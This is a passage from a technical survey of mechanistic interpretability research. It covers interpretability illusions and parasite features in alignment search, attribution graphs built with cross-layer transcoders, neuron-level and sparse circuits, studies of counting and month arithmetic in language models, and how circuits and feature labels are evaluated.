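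This is exactly what a swap of x should produce, but the direction doesn't include n₃. The swap takes information from n₁, which doesn't affect the output, and writes it into n₂, which is normally 0. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. It requires a disconnected direction, which differs between the inputs but has no effect, and a dormant one, which could affect the output but doesn't differ between the inputs.

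Makelov and colleagues expect such pairs to be common in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and an output matrix that reduces them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on the MLP's output. In the task from the mango sentence, DAS found an MLP direction that seemed to carry the positions of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributed very little. Makelov and colleagues don't reject DAS altogether, because they also used it to find a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role.

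The illusion may also explain why researchers can change a fact that a model recalls, such as where a landmark is, by making a small edit to one layer's weights, even when that layer doesn't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is roughly equivalent to a swap along one direction, so it could work by opening a dormant pathway.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), including some of the developers of DAS, objected to the test for illusions. In this test, a researcher splits a direction into a part that changes the output of later weights and a part that doesn't, then repeats the swap using only the first part. If the effect of the swap mostly disappears, the direction counts as illusory.

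Wu and colleagues applied the test to n₃, the neuron that really carries the number. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into two parts. The first, (0, −0.4, 0.8), does not affect the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. The second is (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the correct answer.

This counterexample depends on the length of the second part, which is about 0.45. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales it to 1 and say that this would make the result worse. But the rescaled swap gives an output of 5, so n₃ passes. The misleading direction also passes the rescaled test, because the network has only one output and the readable part of both directions is the same after rescaling. The small network therefore can't show whether the test works.

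Their general point is stronger. Real inputs usually produce states that vary in some directions that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation may well include such a direction. They also doubt that the illusion would have misled researchers studying GPT-2. The IIA for the MLP directions was between 0% and 4.2%, while the model itself was right 91.6% of the time, so a researcher using this standard measure would have concluded that DAS had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had instead used the relative change in the margin between the two names.

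The dispute is partly about the purpose of an explanation. Wu and colleagues regard a direction's control over the output as a real fact about the network, whether or not ordinary inputs use that direction. Someone could use the misleading direction to steer the copying network, but it is wrong as an account of how the network copies numbers, because n₂ plays no part in the copying.

No input produces the swapped state (3, 2, 1) either, which makes it what Grant and colleagues call a divergent representation. In their terms, raising n₁ to 3 is harmless and raising n₂ to 2 is pernicious, because only n₂ affects the output. A swap can mislead even when the swapped state resembles natural ones, so checking for that resemblance is not a sufficient precaution.

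### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general problem. A parasite feature joins a direction that separates the inputs by some property with one that steers the output, although the network uses the two for unrelated purposes. Neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant.

Their main example concerns English grammar. The number of a subject determines whether the verb is "is" or "are", but its gender makes no difference. Suppose a model stores gender in one coordinate (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman) and number in another (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). The state for "The man next to the counter" is then (−1, −1), and with "woman" it is (1, −1). With a linear map, swapping one coordinate always has the form

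h′ = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

where r is the direction the swap reads and w is the direction it writes. The two can differ as long as r · w = 1. If r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), a swap from "woman" into "man" gives

(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1)

The state (1, 1) is plural, so the model now predicts "are". A swap between two men changes nothing. A researcher could take this as evidence that the model uses gender to choose the verb. A check for unnatural states wouldn't help her, because "The women next to the counter" would also produce the state (1, 1).

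Rotations are safer because they force r and w to be the same. If both are (0.71, 0.71), the swap gives (0, 0), which is only halfway to plural. But if the model stored gender at −3 and 3 instead, the same rotation would give (0, 2), which is plural. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove versions of this result for linear maps and for rotations. Both versions require the inputs to form tight enough groups, and the version for rotations also requires the groups to be far apart.

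To look for parasites in real models, the researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotates the whole state and then applies a general linear map to two of the new coordinates. The researchers then swap one of the two resulting coordinates. In Pythia-1B, these swaps made the subject's gender control the verb much more effectively than swaps using rotations did. In GPT-2 medium, rotations worked about as well as the new maps, possibly because the researchers had also found parasites when using rotations.

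Another experiment used sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The researchers trained a map for Llama 3.1 8B so that the topic would determine the sentiment label: "positive" for entertainment and "negative" for food. On average, swaps between topics made the intended label 37 times more likely relative to the other. The nouns and adjectives in the test sentences were all absent from training, so testing on unfamiliar words doesn't reliably expose a parasite. The match was far from perfect, though, because swaps within a topic also affected the label.

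These algorithms are implausible, but a parasite can also imitate a plausible one. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a 1 into the tens column and gets 91. A published benchmark suggested that Llama 3.1 8B might also use a carry variable. If so, replacing that variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The more flexible maps could produce this change, though rotations couldn't.

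The same maps could also make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. No sensible method of addition adds 7 when it carries, so the maps' success with 10 is weak evidence for a carry variable. Removing the two coordinates from the model barely reduced its accuracy at addition, which was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. This isn't conclusive, because other components may have compensated.

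Sutter, Yao and colleagues propose a more direct diagnosis. They move states to every point on the plane formed by the two coordinates and record how the output changes. For the subject's grammatical number, which does determine the verb, singular and plural inputs each lay in the region that produces their own verb form. For the carry, the "carry" and "no carry" inputs both lay in a region where the answer didn't change. Moving a state from the "carry" group to the "no carry" group therefore had no effect, and the answer changed only when the swap moved the state to a place that neither group occupied.

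This check is useful because a high IIA can't distinguish a parasite from a genuine variable. But it is fairly new, and the paper shows only one genuine variable for comparison. The definition of a parasite also depends on an informal judgement that two directions are causally unrelated. That judgement is easy for gender and verb number, but harder for a carry and a change of 10, which ought to be related in a model that adds. Finding a parasite also doesn't prove that the proposed variable is absent, since Llama may store the carry in a non-linear form that these maps can't detect.

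## Joining features into circuits in large language models

Distributed alignment search starts with an algorithm that a person has proposed. Researchers can instead start with the network by learning a dictionary of features, measuring how the active features affect one another on a given prompt, and inferring the algorithm from the resulting graph. Each node in the graph represents a semantic claim, and each connection represents part of an algorithmic claim.

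Two companion papers from Anthropic set out the best-known version of this approach. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

### Replacing the MLPs

The MLP is the main obstacle to tracing features from layer to layer. Suppose an entry in a sparse autoencoder stands for "Dallas" and one in a later layer stands for "Texas". The first can affect the second through thousands of neurons, and how much it affects each neuron depends on everything else in the state. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way around this. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a wider layer in which few entries are active, so each entry contains its own non-linear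 step.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. Each entry reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ, the entries' activations and the predicted MLP output are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to reduce the squared error in the predicted outputs, with a penalty on active entries.

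The cross-layer design shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of only "Copenhagen" features, each reinforcing the next. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with features in the first layer.

Substituting the transcoder for every MLP gives a replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, disagreeing on half of these prompts makes the replacement a poor basis for explaining the original.

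The researchers therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study:

1. They run the original model and record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They add this difference back as a fixed error term.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, so each head divides its attention exactly as it did in the original run.
3. They freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream.

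The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly, but this is not evidence that the explanation is good. The error terms make up for whatever the transcoder misses, so the outputs would match even if the transcoder had no entries. The quality of the explanation depends on how much of the computation the entries account for.

### From connections to a readable graph

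The only non-linear step left in the local replacement model is each entry's threshold. The input to an entry t is therefore a plain sum, to which an earlier entry s contributes

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the sum of the effects along every direct route from s to t, including routes through frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Dallas" entry has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" entry, so it contributes 3. If "Texas" also receives 0.5 from other entries and 1 from an error term, the total is 4.5, and "Dallas" supplies two thirds of it.

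These contributions are the connections in an attribution graph. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active entries, the error terms and the likely outputs. Error terms have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a researcher who traces an effect back to an error term cannot trace it any further.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They make all the contributions positive and scale them so that those entering each node add up to 1. If A now stands for the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of every length is

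B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose the output "Austin" gets 40% of its input directly from "Texas" and 60% from a "say Austin" entry, which gets half its input from "Texas". The influence of "Texas" on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Removing the least influential nodes typically shrinks the graph about tenfold and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group them by hand. In one example, the model had to give the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, but they mattered here only because the word starts with D, so the researchers treated them as one node. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

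### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do so by first working out that the state is Texas, or by recalling a direct association between Dallas and Austin. After grouping, the attribution graph had these main paths:

- "Dallas" entries activate "Texas" entries, which promote "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin" entries.
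- "Capital" entries activate "say a capital" entries, which promote "Austin" in the same two ways.
- "Dallas" entries also promote "Austin" directly, without going through "Texas".

So the graph contains both the two-step procedure and a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but barely changed "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

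In the most informative test, the researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with "California" entries. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, though some required a stronger intervention.

This resembles an interchange intervention on a variable for the state. One advantage over a learned alignment is that the researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, and nobody had trained the "California" entries to produce "Sacramento". But the researchers also chose the strength of the intervention, so it may have created activations that the model never produces by itself. Some of the agreement with the graph was also automatic, because the procedure holds activations at the chosen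 values over a range of layers, where the direct effects have to match the graph. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

In 2024 Davies and Khakzar found no account of how a real model transforms its representations from layer to layer. The Dallas graph gives such an account for a production model, tracing the steps from a city to its state to the state's capital, but only for a single sentence. It also represents each step as a lookup and doesn't explain how the model finds the state from the city.

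### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms even in those cases.

The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million entries, with an average of 235 active on each token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. What the transcoder fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal. In one attempted jailbreak with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

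Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether the graphs predict what happens in the original model. The influence of one node on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first node on the second. When they made the same changes in the original and replacement models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are thus more reliable for short steps than for the long chains that an algorithmic explanation most needs.

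Other researchers can now use the method through the public software package *circuit-tracer*, which builds the graphs and runs interventions on their entries. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small that matched 59% of tokens. This isn't clear evidence of improvement over 50%, because the model and test data were different. The more important advances have come from choosing other units and studying particular behaviours in more depth.

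### What the graphs leave out

Freezing attention simplifies the arithmetic but removes the explanation of why a head attends where it does. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" promotes the answer, but not that the model attended to it because it came after "Aunt". A graph of the mango sentence could likewise show "Juana" reaching the output, but it would omit how the S-inhibition heads turn attention away from "Kristi", which is the central step in Wang and colleagues' explanation.

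An attention score comes from multiplying a vector at one position by a vector at another, so researchers can divide the score among pairs of features, one from each position. This is difficult because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Later in 2025, another Anthropic team, led by Harish Kamath and Emmanuel Ameisen, added such pairs to attribution graphs.

Each graph also describes a single prompt, and it is hard to combine the graphs into a general algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no entry active on all twelve, although they had expected a general "say during" entry. In GPT-2 small, Goodfire traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which calls for a later year. The most influential entry for one likely answer, 18, mostly promoted large numbers whatever the starting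 year was, so it would promote 62 even if the war started in 1790. Another entry worked only for starting years between about 1706 and 1714. These entries help explain the answer for 1711, but they don't provide a rule for comparing any two years.

One remedy is to compute weights between entries that don't depend on the prompt, by comparing what one entry writes with what another reads. This usually gives large weights between many entries that are never active together, and these connections play no part in the model's behaviour. The approach worked for two-digit addition, where the researchers could test all 10,000 problems. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the entries for a last digit of 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, which has the wrong last digit but is still about the right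 size.

Labels can also be wrong. When the researchers used samples of ordinary text to label the addition entries, they thought the entry for "6 + 9" detected any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label only because they could plot the entry's response to every problem, which is impossible for a concept such as harmfulness.

Finally, the replacement may compute the right output in a different way from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrated this in a small Boolean network, where the transcoder turned a multi-step circuit into a sum of one-step circuits. Suppose one layer computes P = (A and B), and the next computes Q = (P and C). A faithful transcoder has an entry for P in the first layer and one for Q in the second, so both are active when A, B and C are all true. A cross-layer transcoder can instead have one first-layer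 entry that detects all three and outputs both P and Q, and another that detects A and B without C. At most one entry is then active, which lowers the penalty, but the graph no longer shows that Q depends on P. The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

The intermediate step "Texas" appears in the Dallas graph even though the method tends to remove such steps, which makes it more credible. The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" is less certain, because it is the kind of shortcut the transcoder might have introduced.

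### Circuits made of neurons

Building the graph from the model's own neurons avoids the replacement's errors and the need to train it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (January 2026) argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons had underrated neurons, because researchers had usually compared dictionary entries with the coordinates of the MLP's output, which have no special meaning. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

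The scoring method mattered too. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another and averages the gradients along the way. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs one backward pass through a version of the model with attention patterns and other non-linear factors frozen. A neuron's score is

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

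where v(x) and v(x′) are its activations on the two prompts, and m is the margin between the two possible answers.

They tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". The model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb when they replaced the activations of all but about 200 neurons with averages, and lost nearly all of it when they removed those 200 instead. They also repeated the Dallas experiment on the instruction-tuned version of the model and found small groups of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state. Steering these groups changed the model's answer.

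Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but they measured how interpretable the units were and how much of the model's general computation they captured. Arora and colleagues measured how few units control one behaviour. The two results needn't conflict, because two hundred neurons can control the model's choice of verb without being easy to describe. The neuron circuits make the Dallas result more convincing, because a different kind of unit in a different model led to a similar account. However, the attention heads stay active during these tests, and the method doesn't explain where they attend, so it improves the explanation of the circuit's nodes more than that of its connections.

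### Training networks with few connections

Changing how a network is trained can also make it easier to trace, an approach that Barez and colleagues call interpretability by design. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing almost all of their weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed every part of the model that wasn't needed. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss.

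One task was to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit, one neuron in the first MLP detects quotation marks and another distinguishes the two kinds. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The circuit explains both where the head attends and what it copies, and every connection in it is a weight in the actual model.

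This explanation is more complete than the Dallas graph, but the model it explains was designed to be interpretable. Sparse models need much more computation than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues had only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, so their work doesn't yet meet Davies and Khakzar's challenge for the models people use.

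### Counting characters to the end of a line

Many documents limit the width of their lines, and a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. It receives tokens instead of visible lines, so it must compute how far along the current line it is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

In one prompt the lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". It has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with its space, so the model starts a new line. In a matching prompt about tin, the word needs only 4 and stays on the line. The procedure is

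remaining = line width − current count

new line if length of next word > remaining

An attribution graph suggested these variables. Ten dictionary entries responded to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35–55 and 45–65. The researchers averaged the model's states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages formed a twisting curve, with the ten entries spaced along it. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation.

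A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so someone who used only that probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the curve is a compromise between a single direction, which would not separate the values well enough, and a separate dimension for each of the 150 values, which would take up too much space. When they replaced the curve's six coordinates with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction about the line break. Removing these dimensions made the model's predictions substantially worse only where the next token was a line break.

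Attention heads can also use this curve to subtract the character count from the line width. The line width lies on a similar curve, and some heads rotate one curve relative to the other before comparing them. If both curves were circles with 2 degrees per character, a width of 50 would be at 100° and a count of 42 at 84°. A head that rotates the count by 16° would line the two up, so its attention score would be highest when 8 characters remain. A count of 20 would be rotated to 56°, and the match would be weaker. Several heads with different rotations together give a more precise estimate of the remaining space.

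The model then stores the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. In a simplified picture with one coordinate for each, the aluminum prompt is at (8, 9) and the tin prompt at (8, 4). The line where the two coordinates are equal separates the cases that need a line break from those that don't, so a later linear step can make the decision.

Of the accounts here, this one best meets the 2024 challenge. It follows the variables through several layers of a production model, from token lengths to the decision, and explains why heads attend where they do. It also covers line widths from 15 to 150 characters rather than one prompt. The semantic and algorithmic parts are more convincing together than either would be alone. On its own, the curve might have been an accident of how the researchers plotted the states, and the subtraction would have been a guess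 if nobody had found a representation that makes it possible.

The method is hard to extend, though. The researchers could plot the curve because they knew the variable was a number, and the analysis took them a long time. They first tried probing and patching without looking at the graph, but made little progress because they were probing for slightly different quantities than the model uses. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found similar position entries in open models, but automatic labels often missed what the entries do in counting. A graph made with those labels might not have suggested the procedure.

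### Adding months in base 10

The shape of a representation doesn't always reveal the procedure that uses it, as it does in the line-breaking task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. But the model arranges the months in a circle, which could suggest that it moves six steps around the circle, as the networks trained on modular addition do.

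They used distributed alignment search to follow three variables at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either input produced the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, accuracy when swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer began to work. The same happened with weekdays, hours and plain sums, which suggested that one mechanism serves all four. No circle of answers appeared at that position until layers 22–25, so the model seems to use the circle to represent the input and output but not to do the calculation.

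Learned swaps can succeed for the wrong reasons, but the researchers ran a stronger test by patching states between tasks, which neither set of swaps had been trained to do. When they patched the state from "6+8=" into questions about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made it output 14. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but they produced different numbers when patched into addition. This is good evidence against a calculation on the circle of months, which would have treated 3 and 15 alike.

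The sum has a geometry of its own. For a sum n, the model stores points on several circles:

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)) for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100

The first three circles give the last digit, so 4 and 14 share the same points on them, but the circle with T = 20 puts them on opposite sides. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 are identical on every circle. This may help explain the odd result that patching from "six months after August" sometimes raised the probability of 114 as well as 14.

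In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, perform the addition for all the tasks. They form separate clusters, each computing the sum for one period. Feucht and colleagues could also set the sum directly by moving a state to another number's points on the circles. This worked even in the questions about months, although they had located the circles using only addition problems. They had to amplify the signal to ten times its usual strength, so the model probably uses other information too.

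This account also largely meets the challenge. It traces how a pretrained model turns a month into a number, uses it in a sum and converts the result back into a month. The explanation is most detailed for one MLP and less detailed for the conversion from 14 to February. That conversion matters for predicting errors. Patching showed that the model had the correct sum in 63% of the cases where it gave the wrong month, such as twenty months after October.

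### Operations that work across tasks

If one addition mechanism can serve months, hours and plain numbers, researchers might be able to find other shared operations and run them in new combinations. Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Latent Assembly*, tried this in November 2026. They define an operation by how it changes a value, not by which heads or neurons carry it out. For each operation O they learn a map that writes a value z into the model's state and another that reads a value from a later state. The operation passes if

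read(run(write(z))) ≈ O(z)

where "run" means letting the layers in between work as usual. This is close to the condition for causal abstraction, with the extra demand that the result must work as an input to other operations.

The first test of the method used transformers compiled from known programs. The method correctly identified whether two pieces of computation were the same operation in all 66 comparisons, while comparing the attention heads they used gave the right answer in only 33. The same operation can therefore occur in different parts of a model, which helps with the problem of several circuits fitting one behaviour.

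One hypothesis is that pretrained models answer questions about tables of people by first selecting a record (SELECT) and then retrieving a field from it (LOAD). In one experiment, researchers took the intermediate state from a prompt asking for Alice's job and moved it into a second prompt, which had a different table and asked for Bob's city. The model then gave Alice's city from the second table rather than her job from the first, so the state specifies which record to read and doesn't hold the answer itself. This happened every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and 83% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B.

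Finally, they chained three operations learned from separate tasks: retrieving a value, adding to it and comparing the result. On a new sensor-calibration task, the chain was right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a reference that used the model's own states. When they changed a value at the start of the chain, the final behaviour changed as predicted in 99% of cases.

Chen and colleagues' operations come closer to a general algorithm than any single attribution graph does, because they work with new inputs and in new combinations, and they span several layers of real models. But an operation describes what a block of layers does without explaining how. In Qwen, for instance, LOAD takes place between layers 34 and 42, and the learned map doesn't show what the heads and neurons in those layers contribute. The researchers also designed the tasks to have a rigid structure. And a model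 may not normally use an operation that they can run inside it. They tested for this in Qwen and Gemma and found that the models' own computations use the subspaces through which the operations receive their inputs.

### Fillers and roles

Most features in an attribution graph are single concepts, such as "Texas". Many tasks also require a model to represent how concepts relate. A plain sum of features for "Juana", "Kristi" and "gave" would be the same whichever of them was the giver. In August 2026 Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, proposed that models represent such structure with tensor products, an older idea from cognitive science. Each item, or filler, combines with a vector for its role:

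h = W vec(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other to give a matrix. "Vec" flattens the matrix into one long list, which W and b convert into an activation.

Suppose the fillers are Juana = (1, 2) and Kristi = (3, 1), and the roles are giver = (1, 0) and receiver = (0, 1). If Juana gives something to Kristi, the matrix has (1, 2) as its first column and (3, 1) as its second. If Kristi gives something to Juana, the columns are swapped. A plain sum of the fillers is (4, 3) in both cases.

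Several methods follow from this format. A linear probe for the giver recovers the first column, and patching can replace one column without changing the other. Changing the giver from Juana to Kristi always adds the same vector, whoever the receiver is, which explains analogies like those in word vectors. Zhang and McCoy also derive sparse autoencoders from the format. Their versions of these tools performed about as well as the standard ones.

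The format described small recurrent networks very well. When the researchers replaced the networks' states with the format's approximations of them, the output was still correct 99.97% of the time. For transformers, they used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" and assigned the roles by hand. The approximation explained over 90% of the variation in models that produce sentence embeddings, but for ordinary language models they report only that it explained over 60%. Ordinary language models may therefore represent even these simple sentences with a good deal of structure the format doesn't describe.

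The proposal is therefore a semantic hypothesis. It doesn't meet the 2024 challenge, because it describes one vector per sentence and doesn't explain how a model builds the pairs or uses them in later layers. It could still improve an attribution graph by making the nodes more specific. A researcher would learn more about the mango sentence from a node for "Juana as the giver" than from separate nodes for "Juana" and "giver", provided that later layers use the two together.

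## How explanations are tested against what the model does

Every explanation implies a prediction about the model. A circuit should still work when researchers switch off the rest of the network, and a feature's label should fit text other than the examples used to write it. Testing these predictions has exposed many errors, but wrong or incomplete explanations can still pass most of the tests.

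### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their circuit for the mango task by three criteria. Write F(M) for the full model's average margin, and F(C) for the average margin after ablating everything outside the circuit C. C \ K is the circuit without some set of its parts K, and M \ K is the model without them. The criteria use these quantities:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

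incompleteness for K = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

minimality score of part v, given K = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model. It is complete if the circuit and the model still perform alike after any set of the circuit's parts is removed from both. It is minimal if removing any single part changes the circuit's performance substantially, either from the intact circuit or after certain other parts have been removed.

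Suppose a model has three parts, A, B and D. D does nothing. A and B can each find the right name, and either one is enough for a margin of 4.

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Worst incompleteness | Lowest score of any part, at its best K |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A, B and D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A circuit containing only A reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly but leaves out B, which is half of the mechanism. Removing A from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because the circuit's margin drops to 0 while the model's stays at 4. The minimality score needs the set K for a similar reason, since removing A from a circuit that contains both A and B changes nothing unless B has also been removed.

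The full circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and three other heads. Its gap was only 0.1, so it was the more faithful of the two. The researchers found its faults when they removed random groups of heads or a whole class at once. When they searched for the most damaging groups, both circuits did about equally badly. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody can check completeness exhaustively.

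Averages can also hide errors. If a circuit's margin is 2 too high on half the sentences and 2 too low on the rest, its faithfulness gap is 0.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) shows why a preference for small circuits doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. In its example, A and B each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. A alone and B alone are equally small and equally faithful, and the model is symmetrical, so any choice between them is arbitrary. Swaps work better here than ablations. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, the model outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only A still predicts 0. Only the circuit with both parts predicts the result of every such intervention. The researchers knew which interventions would separate the pathways in this example, but researchers rarely know this for a language model.

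### Scoring the label of a feature

A label such as "female first name" predicts when a neuron or dictionary entry will be active. Dictionaries can have more than 100,000 entries, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels and a judge model test them. In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the judge model uses the label to predict the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

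Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues proposed two methods in 2024 that take less compute. In detection, the judge picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on those tokens.

A label can pass these tests even if it is too broad. Suppose a dictionary entry is active only on "mango" but its label is "fruit". If the test mixes ten passages about mangoes with ten random ones, the judge will probably sort all 20 correctly. Having a model write new texts that fit the label would show that it is too broad, because the entry would stay inactive on the ones about apples and pears. But this method would not detect a label that is too narrow. If the entry is active on all fruit and the label is "mango", every text written to fit the label will activate it.

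Scores also depend on the choice of passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on random fragments of text than on a mixture that included the fragments with the strongest activations, though the learned features still did better than the baselines. A label therefore often fits a feature's strongest activations better than the rest of its range.

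Labels can also score misleadingly well when similar models write and grade them. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used only that description to classify 20 new texts. Neurons in the sparse model scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.667 in a dense model of the same width, 0.605 in a dense model with the same loss, and 0.5 for guessing. The same judge graded all the models, so the difference between them is fairly convincing, but the score of 0.866 is harder to interpret by itself. GPT-4o-mini might write "formal tone" for a narrower pattern and later apply the phrase in the same narrow way. The label would then score well even though a person would sort the texts differently. A judge from another developer would reduce this risk but probably not eliminate it, because language models learn from much the same text.

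### Descriptions of whole activations

Some newer systems turn an entire activation into text instead of labelling features one by one. Barez and colleagues describe Patchscopes, a 2024 system that relies on the model's own ability to write. A researcher takes an activation from one prompt and inserts it at the question mark in another, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The pattern leads the model to name whatever the inserted activation represents. The description can be distorted if that activation is unlike anything the model normally has at that position.

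LatentQA avoids this by fine-tuning a language model, called a verbaliser, to answer questions about activations. Its training data come from prompts with a known instruction, such as to reply with a sense of "triumphant hubris". The verbaliser receives an activation from that prompt and a question about how the assistant writes its replies, and learns to answer that they convey self-assured victory. Two later systems, Activation Oracles and Predictive Concept Decoders, use more varied training data.

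A verbaliser can give a correct answer that the activation doesn't contain. Suppose a researcher gives it the state at "to" in the mango sentence and asks who the giver is. The verbaliser might reconstruct the sentence from the state and infer "Kristi" from it, even if the model under study never identified the giver. Barez and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found this kind of shortcut to be severe and common in existing verbalisers.

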